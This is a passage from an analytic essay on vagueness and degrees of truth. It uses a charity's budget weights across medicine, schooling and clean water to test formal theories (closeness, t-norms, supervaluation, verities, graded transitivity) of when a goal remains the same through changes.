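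where $d$ is the distance between the two goals and $k$ is not too large. Continuity in the mathematician's sense is a slightly different condition. If $S$ fell smoothly from 1 to 0 while a thousandth of the budget moved, it would be continuous, but it would violate closeness for anyone who thinks 1,000 dollars in a million is a very small difference. Conversely, a scale with a thousand evenly spaced degrees has gaps in it, yet the gaps are small enough for closeness. Smith himself allows that a large finite number of degrees might do.

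### Tolerance

Closeness is weaker than tolerance, the principle that very small differences never matter:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((Fx \wedge x \sim_F y) \rightarrow Fy\big).$$

If tolerance held for "same goal", the 95 small steps to Change B would leave the goal the same, and so would further steps to a charity that spends everything on schooling. Beall's *Vague Intensions* describes the difficulty in terms of cutoffs. Tolerance rules them out, but a vague word can't mark real distinctions without them.

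Under closeness, small losses of truth add up over the steps. Closeness also explains why tolerance is tempting, since people easily mistake "almost as true" for "just as true". With only two truth values, anyone who rejects tolerance must accept opposite verdicts on two neighbouring goals, which Smith calls the jolt problem.

In *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2024) argue that three values are enough to avoid the jolt and even preserve tolerance. Their middle value, 0.5, can mean "both true and false", or that competent speakers may answer either way. They count an argument as valid if its conclusion is never wholly false when its premises are wholly true. Suppose it is wholly true that the goal is the same after 50 steps, and wholly true that the 51st step is very small. Then it cannot be wholly false that the goal is the same after 51 steps, but it may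 be only 0.5 true. A statement that is only 0.5 true cannot serve as a premise for the next step, so the steps cannot be chained together even though each is valid on its own.

Smith objects that no third value can be very close to both truth and falsity, because the two are as far apart as possible. Cobreros and colleagues reply that black and white are also opposites, yet the whole range of greys borders on both. This comparison works only if the middle value covers a range of cases rather than a single point halfway between truth and falsity.

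They also prove that the extra values don't affect which arguments are valid. Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least 0.5 true whenever all its premises are more than 0.5 true. When Cobreros and colleagues add statements of similarity to his system in the way they propose, it validates exactly the same arguments as their three-valued system.

This is a serious challenge to a degree theory of goals. Comparing the two changes doesn't require degrees of truth, because the distance already shows that Change B moved the budget further than Change A, just as ages show who is younger. But three truth values cannot give a graded answer to the question of whether a goal is still the same. If water weights of 0.049 and 0.01 both fall in the middle category, "Is this still the same goal?" gets the same answer for both, although the second is much nearer to a clear replacement.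 That is acceptable if the only aim is to avoid paradox, but anyone who wants the answer to guide how strongly to object to a change has a reason to want more values.

### Two conversions

Take the central weights as the original goal for the moment. Change A is then at a distance of 0.05 and Change B at 0.095. The simplest conversion subtracts the distance from 1, and a steeper one subtracts five times the distance, stopping at zero:

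$$S_1 = 1 - d, \qquad S_5 = \max(0,\; 1 - 5d).$$

Under the first, the goal is the same to degree 0.95 after Change A and 0.905 after Change B. Under the second, the degrees are 0.75 and 0.525.

Both conversions satisfy closeness. By the triangle inequality, moving a thousandth of the budget changes the distance from the original by at most 0.001, so it changes $S_1$ by at most 0.001 and $S_5$ by at most 0.005. Closeness would rule out a slope of 1,000, but it doesn't determine whether the slope should be 1 or 5, or whether the conversion should be a straight line or a gentle curve.

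If an agent accepts any change that leaves its goal at least 0.9 the same, it accepts both changes under $S_1$ and neither under $S_5$. Oddly, under $S_1$ no division of money among these three causes is a wholly different goal. Giving the whole budget to clean water, for example, moves only 0.9 of the money, because water already had a tenth, so the goal would still be 0.1 the same. Under $S_5$, the goal is wholly different once a fifth of the money has moved. Anyone who is sure that moving a fifth is enough to make it a different goal has a reason to prefer $S_5$, but that is a judgement about charities and does not follow from how close the goals are.

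The degree of truth also depends on how distance is measured. If distance is measured from the whole set of old sharpenings, Change A is at 0 and Change B is at 0.045, so the goal is entirely the same after Change A, as Fine's test requires.

| Distance measured from | Conversion | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central weights | $1 - d$ | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| Central weights | $1 - 5d$ | 0.75 | 0.525 |
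| Old sharpenings | $1 - d$ | 1 | 0.955 |
| Old sharpenings | $1 - 5d$ | 1 | 0.775 |

All four rows satisfy closeness and rank Change A above Change B. If the goal really was vague, the last two rows seem better because they don't penalise the charity for making it more precise.

### Weatherson's objections

Smith defines vagueness as closeness, and Weatherson (2004), in *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness*, argues that this definition fails. Some of the counterexamples are artificial, such as "tall or shorter than 150 cm" applied to women. This predicate is vague because "tall" is vague, but it wholly applies to a woman of 149.9 cm and wholly fails to apply to one of 150.1 cm, which violates closeness. Smith's amendment is that a predicate is partly vague if it satisfies closeness non-trivially over some part of its range.

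Weatherson then raises the figure to a height at which a woman is tall but not definitely tall, say 170 cm. Every woman is now either tall or shorter than 170 cm, so the predicate applies to all women and has no boundary. But a woman of 170.1 cm is still a borderline case, so the predicate seems to be vague without having a vague boundary.

A degree theorist can resist this example. If the woman of 170.1 cm is tall to degree 0.7, the predicate is true of her only to degree 0.7, so it is no longer wholly true of everyone. In a later paper, *Vagueness as Indeterminacy*, Weatherson concedes that, on Smith's logical assumptions, such a predicate may be impossible to define.

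Another objection is that closeness covers only predicates, whereas words like "very" and "most", names like "the Outback", and even maps and pictures can be vague. The later paper compares "very" with "doubly", an invented modifier with a precise meaning. "Very tall" and "doubly tall" both satisfy closeness because "tall" is vague, so the test cannot show whether the modifier is vague too. This seems right as a criticism of closeness as a general definition of vagueness, but it matters little here because "is the same goal as the original" is a predicate. However, closeness does not explain what makes the goal itself vague, and that still requires something like admissible sharpenings.

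Weatherson's remaining objection matters more for goals. Suppose two friends loosely agree to meet for lunch soon after midday. It is vague when one of them counts as late, but "he's late" might jump from 0.6 to 0.8 true at quarter past, because people pay attention to round figures. Similarly, cutting water's share of a budget from 10.1 to 9.9 per cent might count for more than cutting it from 9.9 to 9.7, because the first cut crosses 10 per cent.

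According to Weatherson, Smith said in conversation that he was prepared to call such predicates only partially vague. Weatherson finds this excessive, since "very late for the meeting" is as clearly vague as any predicate. For a theory of goals, the jump matters more than whether the predicate is called partially vague, because if sameness jumps at 10 per cent, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss of sameness there.

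A defender could reply that 10.1 and 9.9 per cent are not very similar, because crossing the 10 per cent mark is itself a relevant difference. That may be true of a charity that has promised its donors a tenth. But the defender needs evidence of this kind, because otherwise the same reply could explain away any jump.

Weatherson also discusses predicates that depend on whole numbers. "An academic with two children has few children" is not close in truth to the same statement about an academic with one child. Goals can also have whole-number features, such as the number of causes a charity supports. There is no step between three causes and two, so if the number of causes matters in its own right, closeness does not limit how much less true it becomes that the charity's goal is the same when it drops one of three.

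### Why 0.905 and not 0.9?

Critics have long complained that degrees of truth are too exact. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) quotes several of them. Susan Haack objected that fuzzy logic requires its users to say that a man of 5 ft 10 in is tall to degree 0.6, for example, rather than 0.5. Rosanna Keefe asked what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Smith accepts Keefe's version of the objection and agrees that nothing seems to determine whether "Bob is bald" is 0.61 or 0.62 true.

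Smith's answer is a theory he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism. The way people use a vague word rules out many ways of assigning degrees of truth but does not narrow them down to one. Williams describes what remains as a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations. Each gives every statement an exact degree, and none is uniquely correct. Smith treats the gradual change within each interpretation as vagueness, and the lack of a single correct interpretation as a separate kind of indeterminacy.

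Suppose the acceptable conversions for the budget are those with slopes from 1 to 5, again measured from the central weights. "The goal is the same after Change B" then has a degree of 0.905 with a slope of 1, 0.9 with a slope of about 1.05, and 0.525 with a slope of 5. The way people use "same goal" can't settle whether the slope should be 1 or 1.05, so the choice between 0.905 and 0.9 is arbitrary. But some claims hold on every acceptable interpretation, such as that the goal is more than half the same after Change B, and that it is more nearly the same after Change A than after Change B.

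Each interpretation has to assign degrees to all statements together. If a theorist instead gave each statement a separate range (0.75 to 0.95 for Change A and 0.525 to 0.905 for Change B), the ranges would permit 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, a combination that no acceptable conversion produces.

One may ask why the slopes stop at exactly 5. Smith thinks "acceptable interpretation" is not itself vague, although it too may lack a single correct meaning. Williams doubts this, because linguists' actual theories of meaning explain words with other ordinary, vague words, which brings vagueness back in.

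The cloud of acceptable interpretations may make the degrees unnecessary, since each interpretation could draw a sharp line between same and different, as on Fine's theory. Smith replies that every such line creates an arbitrary jump from true to false, which smooth interpretations avoid. But sharp lines can produce the same numbers. Suppose each acceptable line puts the end of the old goal at some distance between 0 and 0.2, with the lines spread evenly over that range. Change B, at 0.095, leaves the goal the same on 52.5 per cent of the lines, and Change A does so on 75 per cent, which match the values of $S_5$. Williams prefers a theory of this sort, in which degrees come from counting sharp interpretations. For a single statement about a single goal, the figures don't favour either theory, because the theories differ only on compound statements.

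Other writers think it is a mistake to demand a uniquely correct number. Marra quotes the logician Petr Hájek, who held that fuzzy logic studies sound inference and should not assign degrees to particular statements. Marra adds that fixing an exact degree is a strong extra assumption, and that one can instead assume only that the degree lies in a given set. Cook, in *Vagueness and mathematical precision*, treats a formal theory of a vague language as a model and not a description. On this view the last digit of 0.905 is a by-product of the mathematics. Cook's answer is simpler than Smith's, but it leaves the user to decide which features of the model to take seriously. With Smith's cloud, the user can at least test whether a claim holds on every acceptable interpretation.

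### A goal with an absolute priority

The budget always had a rate of exchange, because enough medicine could make up for any loss of water. Some goals have no such rate, such as those of a charity that gives clean water absolute priority over medicine. The charity prefers the option with more clean water, however small the difference, so it would choose one extra well over a million clinics. It considers medicine only to break ties.

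Now someone swaps the two words in its rules, so that medicine comes first. The edit is tiny, but the charity will now give up every well for one extra clinic. If the amounts of water and medicine vary independently across options, the swap reverses half of all choices between two options. If the charity divides a fixed sum between the two causes, the swap reverses every choice, because more for one always means less for the other. Calling this nearly the same goal would be absurd, so closeness appears to fail.

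It fails only if the length of the edit is a relevant respect, and there is good evidence that it isn't. Suppose the charity also lists schooling third. Swapping medicine and schooling is an edit of the same length as the first swap, but it affects only choices between options that tie on water. If amounts of water vary continuously, there are hardly any such ties, and the charity behaves almost exactly as before. EPIC and STARC cannot measure this difference, because no single numerical score can represent an absolute priority over continuously varying amounts. The ranking measure from the previous section, the share of reversed pairs, can. It counts the first swap as a large change, so closeness does not require sameness to stay high.

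This reply differs from the excuse about round figures because it relies on a measure that anyone could have chosen before hearing of the example. But the relevant respects are not always obvious. Weatherson notes that people can use a word like "good" competently while disagreeing about what makes things good. "Same goal" may be such a term. One person might judge whether two goals are the same by the choices they lead to, and another by the reasons behind them.

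A harder case for closeness keeps water first but makes its priority slightly less than absolute. Suppose the charity now counts a unit of medicine as worth a hundredth of a unit of water. If the amounts of each vary evenly between 0 and 1, this reverses only about one choice in 300, so the goal has hardly changed when measured by the share of reversed pairs. Yet the charity used to never trade water for medicine, and now it will give up some water for enough medicine. A founder who cared about the "never" could reasonably say that her goal is gone.

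One way to respond is to measure goals by the choices they lead to. A defender of closeness can then say that the goal is almost entirely the same, and that the founder is focusing on a principle that rarely affects what the charity does. This is plausible if the amounts stay small. It is less plausible if the charity may one day have to choose between one village's water and an enormous quantity of medicine, because the two goals would lead to different decisions in the case that matters most to her.

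The alternative is to count absoluteness as a relevant respect. A goal either has a rate of exchange between water and medicine or lacks one, so this respect, like the number of causes, has no intermediate values. The old and new goals are then not very similar, so closeness permits a large drop in sameness between them. This saves the principle, but it means that sameness varies smoothly only among goals that have rates of exchange. It can jump where an absolute priority begins, even though the share of reversed choices is close to zero. The founder's complaint supports this second response. If the response is correct, a degree theorist cannot infer from a small ranking distance alone that a goal with an absolute priority has stayed nearly the same.

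## Combining degrees when a goal has several parts

A change may preserve some of the three parts of the charity's goal better than others. Suppose it is 0.9 true that the commitment to medicine survived a change, 0.8 true that the commitment to schooling did, and 0.4 true that the commitment to clean water did. If the goal survives only when all three commitments do, then the degree to which "the goal survived" is true depends on the rule for combining degrees of truth in an "and" statement.

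### Three rules for "and"

Fuzzy logics usually compute "A and B" with a t-norm, a function that takes the degrees of A and B and returns the degree of the whole. *Almost Identical with Itself* (Saario, 2020) gives four conditions that a t-norm $*$ must meet. The order of the parts makes no difference, and neither does their grouping. Raising the degree of one part never lowers the result. Finally, $x * 1 = x$, so adding a wholly true part changes nothing.

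These four conditions don't guarantee continuity. A rule that returns 0 unless one of the two degrees is exactly 1 meets all of them. Under that rule, if medicine survives completely and schooling survives to degree 0.8, the result is 0.8, but if medicine survives only to degree 0.999, the result is 0. Saario therefore considers only continuous t-norms. Three of them are basic, because every other continuous t-norm combines them on different parts of the scale.

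| Rule | $x * y$ | Degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | Water raised to 0.5 | Medicine raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | the smaller of $x$ and $y$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Product | $xy$ | 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Łukasiewicz | $x + y - 1$, or 0 if that is negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under the minimum rule, the goal's degree equals that of its worst-preserved part, so restoring medicine completely does not raise it. Under the product rule, halving the degree of any part halves the result. The Łukasiewicz rule adds the losses and subtracts the total from 1. The three parts have lost 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which leaves 0.1. A gain in one part makes up for an equal loss in another, but once the losses total 1, further losses make no difference.

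Under any t-norm, the degree to which the whole goal survives is at most the degree for its worst-preserved part, because $x * y$ can never exceed $x * 1$, which is $x$. Someone who thinks the charity's goal mostly survived may be averaging the parts, which gives 0.7 here. An average is a reasonable measure of how much of the goal is left, but it doesn't measure the degree to which all the parts survive.

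The product and Łukasiewicz rules also depend on how one divides the goal into parts. Suppose someone lists primary and secondary schooling separately, and each survived to degree 0.8. The product falls from 0.288 to 0.23 and the Łukasiewicz result from 0.1 to 0, although the change to the charity is the same. The minimum stays at 0.4. It is the only t-norm for which $x * x = x$ at every degree, so that repeating a part never changes the result. (If $x \le y$, then $x = x * x \le x * y \le x$, so $x * y$ must be the smaller of the two.) This is a good reason to prefer the minimum when nobody can say what the natural parts of a goal are.

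### Conditionals and graded refinement

A new goal refines an old one if every sharpening that the new goal accepts is one that the old goal accepted. When acceptance comes in degrees, this test needs a rule for "if". Each continuous t-norm supplies one:

$$x \Rightarrow y \;=\; \max\{z : x * z \le y\}.$$

"If A then B" has the highest degree of truth that keeps "A, and if A then B" no truer than B. If A is true to degree $x$ and B to degree $y$, the conditional is wholly true under all three rules when $x \le y$. Otherwise its degree is $y$ under the minimum rule, $y/x$ under the product rule and $1 - x + y$ under the Łukasiewicz rule. For example, if A is 0.8 true and B is 0.4 true, the conditional is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 true, respectively.

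Now let $O(x)$ be the degree to which the old goal accepts sharpening $x$, and $N(x)$ the degree to which the new goal accepts it. Fuzzy logics give a statement about "every" case the degree of its least true instance, or the limit that the instances approach if there is no least true one. The degree to which the new goal refines the old is then

$$\mathrm{Ref}(N,O) \;=\; \inf_x \big(N(x) \Rightarrow O(x)\big).$$

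If every acceptance is 0 or 1, this reduces to the two-way test, with Change A scoring 1 and Change B scoring 0. But in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) see nothing conceptually wrong with degrees of admissibility, and these are useful when the budget's floor for water is vague. The old goal's acceptance of a water weight can then rise evenly from 0 at 0.04 to 1 at 0.06. With schooling kept at 0.3, a precise new goal with water at 0.051 is a refinement to degree 0.55, and one with water at 0.049 is a refinement to degree 0.45. These degrees are nearly equal, although the two-way test gives the two budgets opposite verdicts. All three rules give the same degrees because $1 \Rightarrow y$ is always $y$.

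The rules give different results when the new goal is also vague. For example, if the whole vague floor moves down by 0.004, acceptance then rises from 0 at 0.036 to 1 at 0.056.

| Water weight | New acceptance | Old acceptance | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.050 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
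| 0.055 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.060 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest value | | | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The new goal is a refinement to degree 0.8 under the Łukasiewicz rule and to degree 0 under the other two. However little the floor moves, the new goal slightly accepts some water weight that the old goal wholly rejected, and for that weight the minimum and product conditionals are both 0. Under those two, graded refinement therefore drops from 1 to 0 at the slightest loosening, the kind of jump that degrees were supposed to remove. Under the Łukasiewicz conditional, each thousandth by which the floor moves lowers the degree by 0.05. Anyone who wants graded refinement to satisfy closeness should use the Łukasiewicz conditional, even if they prefer the minimum for "and".

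### Refined and replaced at once

Suppose the new goal sets water at exactly 0.05, so that "the goal was refined" is 0.5 true. If "replaced" means "not refined", then "the goal was replaced" is also 0.5 true. The minimum rule then makes it 0.5 true that the goal was both refined and replaced, even though the two exclude each other by definition.

Fine raised this objection in 1975 with his blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is just as indefinite as "the blob is pink", but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false. Both statements join two indefinite parts, so the parts' truth-values can't explain the difference. A rule is called truth-functional if it computes the value of a compound from the values of its parts alone, and Fine argues that no such rule can preserve the logical relations between borderline statements. Hans Kamp made a similar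 objection the same year. In Timothy Williamson's version, which Iacona and Iaquinto retell, a man is drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true, so under a truth-functional rule "he is awake and he is asleep" would be just as true as either.

The objection also applies to conjunctions that aren't outright contradictions. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, considers two borderline tall men, Tim and the slightly shorter Tek. The minimum rule makes "Tek is tall and Tim is not" around 0.5 true, although nobody could count the shorter man as tall and the taller one as not. Similarly, in the budget, it is 0.45 true that setting water at 0.049 refines the goal, and 0.45 true that setting it at 0.051 does not. By the minimum rule, it is then 0.45 true that the deeper cut is a refinement and the shallower one isn't.

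Smith replies that such objections rest on intuitions about compound sentences that other people do not share. He also doubts that surveys of ordinary speakers could settle the question. Someone can be fully competent with "tall" without having any particular response to "he is tall and he isn't" in a borderline case, just as being competent with a word doesn't determine what color ink they write it in. If so, a theory of meaning need not predict what people say about such sentences.

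This reply is weaker for goals than for tall men. We don't need intuition to know that refinement and replacement exclude each other, because they do so by definition.

Smith's other reply is that fuzzy logic has more than one "and". The Łukasiewicz rule makes "refined and replaced" wholly false whatever the degree of "refined", because $x + (1 - x) - 1 = 0$. It also gives 0 for the claim about the deeper and shallower cuts. But it makes "refined and refined" wholly false too when "refined" is 0.5 true. A theorist can avoid this by using the minimum for some occurrences of "and" and the Łukasiewicz rule for others, since the logics Saario describes contain both, but then has to choose between them case by case. In these examples, the right choice depends on whether the two statements exclude each other, which is the information Fine said the degrees leave out.

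### Confidence in a half-true contradiction

Smith's view that confidence should equal expected degree of truth adds to the problem. Smith uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", so someone who knows that "refined" is exactly half true should be 0.5 confident that the goal was both refined and replaced, and also 0.5 confident that it was refined or replaced.

Smith's logic gives a different result, because it requires only that premises more than 0.5 true never lead to a conclusion less than 0.5 true. "Refined or replaced" can never fall below 0.5, so it counts as a logical truth, while "refined and replaced" can never rise above 0.5, so it counts as a contradiction that implies everything. Williams argues that one reason to care about logic is that we should believe logical truths and reject contradictions. By that standard, the same person should have confidence 1 in the first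 statement and 0 in the second. Williams says Smith can avoid inconsistency, but "only by draining the logic of normative significance". The logic that fits Smith's account of belief is a non-classical one, in which B follows from A if B can never be less true than A.

Graded refinement makes the choice harder. Christian Fermüller, reviewing Smith's book, points out that Smith's notion of validity stops matching classical logic once the language includes the Łukasiewicz conditional, or any other conditional derived from a t-norm. Smith's conditional treats "if A then B" as "not both A and not B", so if A has degree $x$ and B has degree $y$, the conditional has the larger of $1 - x$ and $y$ as its degree. With that conditional, an unchanged vague goal refines itself only to degree 0.5, because some sharpenings are accepted to degree 0.5 both before and after. Apparently, then, no single language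 can have both a classical logic of Smith's kind and a sensible measure of graded refinement.

### Verities

Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, keeps degrees and gives up truth-functionality. She calls her degrees verities, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth, and they combine as probabilities do:

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A) \times v(B \mid A).$$

The last term is a conditional verity, which Keefe explains as the value B would have if one decided to count A as definitely true. Tek is shorter than Tim, so anyone who decides to count Tek as tall must count Tim as tall too, and the verity of "Tim is not tall" given "Tek is tall" is therefore 0. The same calculation gives 0 for the claim that the deeper cut to water refines the goal while the shallower one doesn't, and 0 for "refined and replaced". "Refined and refined" has the same verity as "refined".

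The verities of the three commitments, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, are no longer enough to determine the degree to which the whole goal survived. If the only open question is how strict a standard of survival to apply to all three, then medicine and schooling meet any standard that water meets, and the goal survived to degree 0.4. If the three questions of survival are independent, the degree is 0.288. If counting one commitment as surviving makes it as hard as possible to count the others, the degree is 0.1. The minimum, product and Łukasiewicz rules give these three results respectively, so each rule is correct for one pattern of connections between the parts. When the connections are unknown, we can say only that the goal survived to some degree from 0.1 to 0.4.

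Every classically valid argument remains safe in a limited sense. Call 1 minus a statement's verity its unverity. In a valid argument, the unverity of the conclusion is never more than the sum of the unverities of the premises. The unverities of the three survival claims add up to 0.9, so the claim that all three commitments survived has a verity of at least 0.1. (A long chain of small changes can use up the whole allowance.)

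A theory of verities has to explain where the conditional values come from. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington doesn't say what verities derive from or why they should behave like probabilities. They try to derive both the verities and their probability-like behavior from how concepts relate in a conceptual space. Edgington also suggests that verities and ordinary true-or-false semantics can describe the same phenomenon without competing, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that the two are incompatible.

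Keefe makes the more practical objection that people can often judge the verity of a simple statement by how inclined they are to accept it, but can't judge compound statements this way. "If a goal survives one cut, it survives any cut that is a dollar larger" sounds right, but it has verity 0 across a range of cuts that runs from clear survival of the goal to clear replacement. An agent asking how far its goal survived would therefore have to calculate this from the parts and their connections, rather than rely on how plausible the whole claim seems.

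### Counting sharpenings

Kamp and David Lewis suggested a more concrete way to assign such degrees, using the share of admissible sharpenings on which a statement is true. Williams (2010) points out in *Degree supervaluational logic* that every classical tautology then gets 1, because it is true on all of them, and every contradiction gets 0, because it is true on none.

Iacona and Iaquinto allow the sharpenings to count unequally. They give each sharpening $e$ a weight $P(e)$ for how admissible it is, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the degree of A as

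$$\deg(A) = \sum_{e \,:\, A \text{ is true on } e} P(e).$$

They prove that these degrees are probabilities and that the logic is classical for statements built with "and", "or" and "not". Williams finds complications when the language also has terms for being determinate, or determinate to some degree. Classically valid arguments stay valid, but some rules for deriving new valid arguments from old ones fail, including the rule for chaining two arguments together.

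The sharpenings also capture how the parts of a goal depend on each other. If every admissible combination of schooling and water in the original budget has equal weight, "medicine gets more than half" is true on 11/12 of them and "water gets more than 0.15" on 1/3. Both are true on only 1/4. The product rule would give 0.31 and the minimum rule 0.33. Both figures are too high because the rules ignore that medicine and water compete for the same money. On every sharpening where medicine gets half or less, water gets at least 0.15.

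| Statement | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Share of sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined (water set at 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refined and refined | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refined and replaced | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| All three commitments survived | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4, depending on their connections |

Someone has to choose the weighting, however. When there are infinitely many sharpenings, counting them no longer gives a share, and Williams is agnostic about whether any one weighting is privileged. The 0.5 in the table's first row comes from spreading the possible floors evenly between 0.04 and 0.06. We could also describe the floor as one dollar in every $n$, with $n$ between 16⅔ and 25, and spread the weight evenly over $n$. Setting water at 0.05 is then a refinement to degree 0.6. Neither description seems more natural. A weighting can also create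 jumps, so Closeness requires the weight to be spread out. If half the weight falls on a floor of exactly 0.05, because people like round figures, the degree falls by 0.5 as water drops below that point.

Even with an evenly spread weighting, lowering the floor by 0.004 makes it wholly false that the goal was refined. However one sharpens the old floor, the new one is lower, so the new goal always admits some budgets that the old goal excluded. The same would be true if the floor had moved down by only a ten-thousandth. This assumes that sharpening the old floor also fixes the new one. If one sharpens the two floors independently, the lowered floor is a refinement to degree 0.32, but even an unchanged floor is then a refinement of itself only to degree 0.5.

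The Łukasiewicz conditional gave 0.8 here and varied smoothly, but in its system "refined and refined" is wholly false when "refined" is half true. Someone who counts sharpenings can also get a smooth verdict by asking how far the new goal goes beyond the old one, as measured by the directed distance, instead of whether it does so at all. That distance is 0.004 on every sharpening of the old floor, and any conversion that satisfies closeness will turn it into a degree of sameness near 1.

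## Tracking sameness through a series of changes

Suppose the charity's board revises the budget every year and compares the new weights only with last year's. Each year the members agree that the goal has barely changed. After enough years, the charity spends most of its money on clean water, and nobody would call that its original goal.

This is a sorites paradox about identity. In the heap paradox, the predicate "is a heap" seems to still apply after each small step. Here each step is itself a statement of identity. The first goal is the same as the second, the second is the same as the third, and so on. Identity is transitive, meaning that if $a$ is $b$ and $b$ is $c$, then $a$ is $c$, so the first goal is the same as the last. Saario uses the ancient puzzle of Theseus's ship, whose owners replace its 1,000 planks one at a time. *Cut-offs and their Neighbors* discusses a stranger case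 from the philosopher Graham Priest, in which molecules of scrambled egg replace the molecules of your body one by one.

With only two truth values, one has to hold that replacing some particular plank ends the old ship, that replacing any plank does, or that the ship survives the replacement of all its planks. Saario points out that the reasoning behind the last answer would also apply if the owners removed planks without replacing them, yet a single remaining plank is not a ship.

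### Graded transitivity

A degree theory can keep a weaker form of transitivity. Let $S(x,y)$ be the degree to which goals $x$ and $y$ are the same, and let $*$ be a t-norm, one of the rules for "and" from the previous section. Graded transitivity requires that

$$S(x,y) * S(y,z) \;\le\; S(x,z).$$

The first and third goals must be the same to at least the degree that "the first step kept the goal and the second step kept it" is true. If the only degrees are 0 and 1, this condition is ordinary transitivity. Saario calls $S$ a similarity relation if it also makes every goal fully the same as itself and gives the same degree when the two goals are swapped.

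Each rule for "and" turns graded transitivity into a condition on distances. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, rearranging the terms gives

$$S(x,y) + S(y,z) - 1 \le S(x,z) \iff 1 - S(x,z) \le \big(1 - S(x,y)\big) + \big(1 - S(y,z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the triangle inequality, so 1 minus sameness is a distance. Under the product rule, taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives

$$-\ln S(x,z) \le -\ln S(x,y) - \ln S(y,z),$$

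so the distance is minus the logarithm of sameness, and it is infinite when sameness is 0. Under the minimum rule, 1 minus sameness obeys a stronger inequality:

$$1 - S(x,z) \le \max\big(1 - S(x,y),\; 1 - S(y,z)\big).$$

A distance of this kind is called an ultrametric. The direct route is never longer than the longest leg of a detour.

The rule for "and" therefore limits how we can convert distance into sameness. The two straight-line conversions used earlier, $S_1 = 1 - d$ and $S_5 = \max(0, 1 - 5d)$, satisfy the Łukasiewicz condition but not the product one. If two steps in the same direction each move a tenth of the budget, $S_1$ gives 0.9 for each step and 0.8 for both together, while the product rule requires at least 0.81. Someone who prefers the product rule needs a curve such as $e^{-5d}$. With distance measured from the central weights, this curve makes the goal 0.78 the same after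 Change A and 0.62 after Change B, compared with 0.75 and 0.525 under $S_5$. The curve never reaches 0, so no budget would count as a wholly different goal.

### What a chain of steps guarantees

Suppose the goal after each step is the same as the goal just before it to degree 0.95. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, each step lowers the degree of sameness to the original goal by another 0.05 until it reaches 0. Saario proves that, under this rule, $n$ steps of degree $x$ combine to $\max(0,\; nx - n + 1)$. Under the product rule they combine to $x^n$, and under the minimum rule to $x$.

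| Steps of 0.95 | Łukasiewicz | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

These figures are lower bounds. If the charity moves 5 per cent of its budget from medicine to water one year and back the next, and keeps alternating, it has its original goal after ten years, so the sameness is 1 although the Łukasiewicz floor is 0.5. If it moves 5 per cent from medicine to water every year, $S_1$ falls to 0.5 after ten years, which equals the floor. A floor of 0 means only that the steps alone don't guarantee any sameness. It is better to compare the first and last goals directly, and to use the floor only when no record of the first goal survives.

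Dividing a change into smaller steps doesn't improve the guarantee. In the 95 steps from the central weights to Change B, each step moves a thousandth of the budget, so under $S_5$ each leaves the goal 0.995 the same. The steps together cost 95 × 0.005, which leaves 0.525, the same figure as a direct comparison gives. (An agent that judges each step alone may still resist the series less than it would resist a single large change.)

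The same arithmetic works for vague goals, because the directed distance, which measures how far the new goal goes beyond the old set of admissible sharpenings, obeys the triangle inequality even though it depends on the order of the two goals. Suppose the board fixes water at exactly 0.05 and schooling at 0.3, which is a refinement and so has a distance of 0. The next year it decides that an exact figure is too rigid and allows water anything from 0.04 to 0.06, a distance of 0.01. Then it fixes water at 0.04, which is again a refinement, and keeps loosening and tightening the figure in the same way. After five loosenings and a final tightening, water gets nothing. More than half of the steps were refinements, and none had a distance above 0.01. But adding up the steps gives 0.05, which is also the distance from the original set to the final budget.

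### Why the minimum rule cannot describe gradual change

Under the minimum rule, the first and last goals in a series have at least as high a degree of sameness as the goals just before and after the largest single change. A series of small changes therefore can't add up to a total change. If the last goal is wholly different from the first, at least one step must have produced a goal wholly different from the one before it.

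Adding closeness, in the form that limits how steeply sameness can fall, makes the result absurd. The board can get from any budget to any other in steps small enough that each leaves the goal more than 0.999 the same. The minimum rule then makes the first and last budgets more than 0.999 the same. The argument works for any other number below 1, so every budget would be wholly the same goal as every other. An ultrametric suits things that fall into separate groups, such as animals whose likeness depends only on the smallest class that contains both, but budgets have no such gaps between them.

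A theorist can still use the minimum for the parts of a goal and the Łukasiewicz rule for successive changes. Saario relies here on Llorenç Valverde's 1985 theorem that one can construct any similarity relation by choosing a set of properties, measuring how well two things match on each, and taking the lowest match. Under the Łukasiewicz rule, two things that have a property to degrees $p$ and $q$ match on it to degree $1 - |p - q|$.

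For the budget, the properties are the three causes and the degrees are their weights. Change B alters medicine by 0.05, schooling by 0.045 and water by 0.095, so the lowest match is 0.905, which equals $S_1$. With three causes the two calculations always agree, because the largest change in weight must offset the other two.

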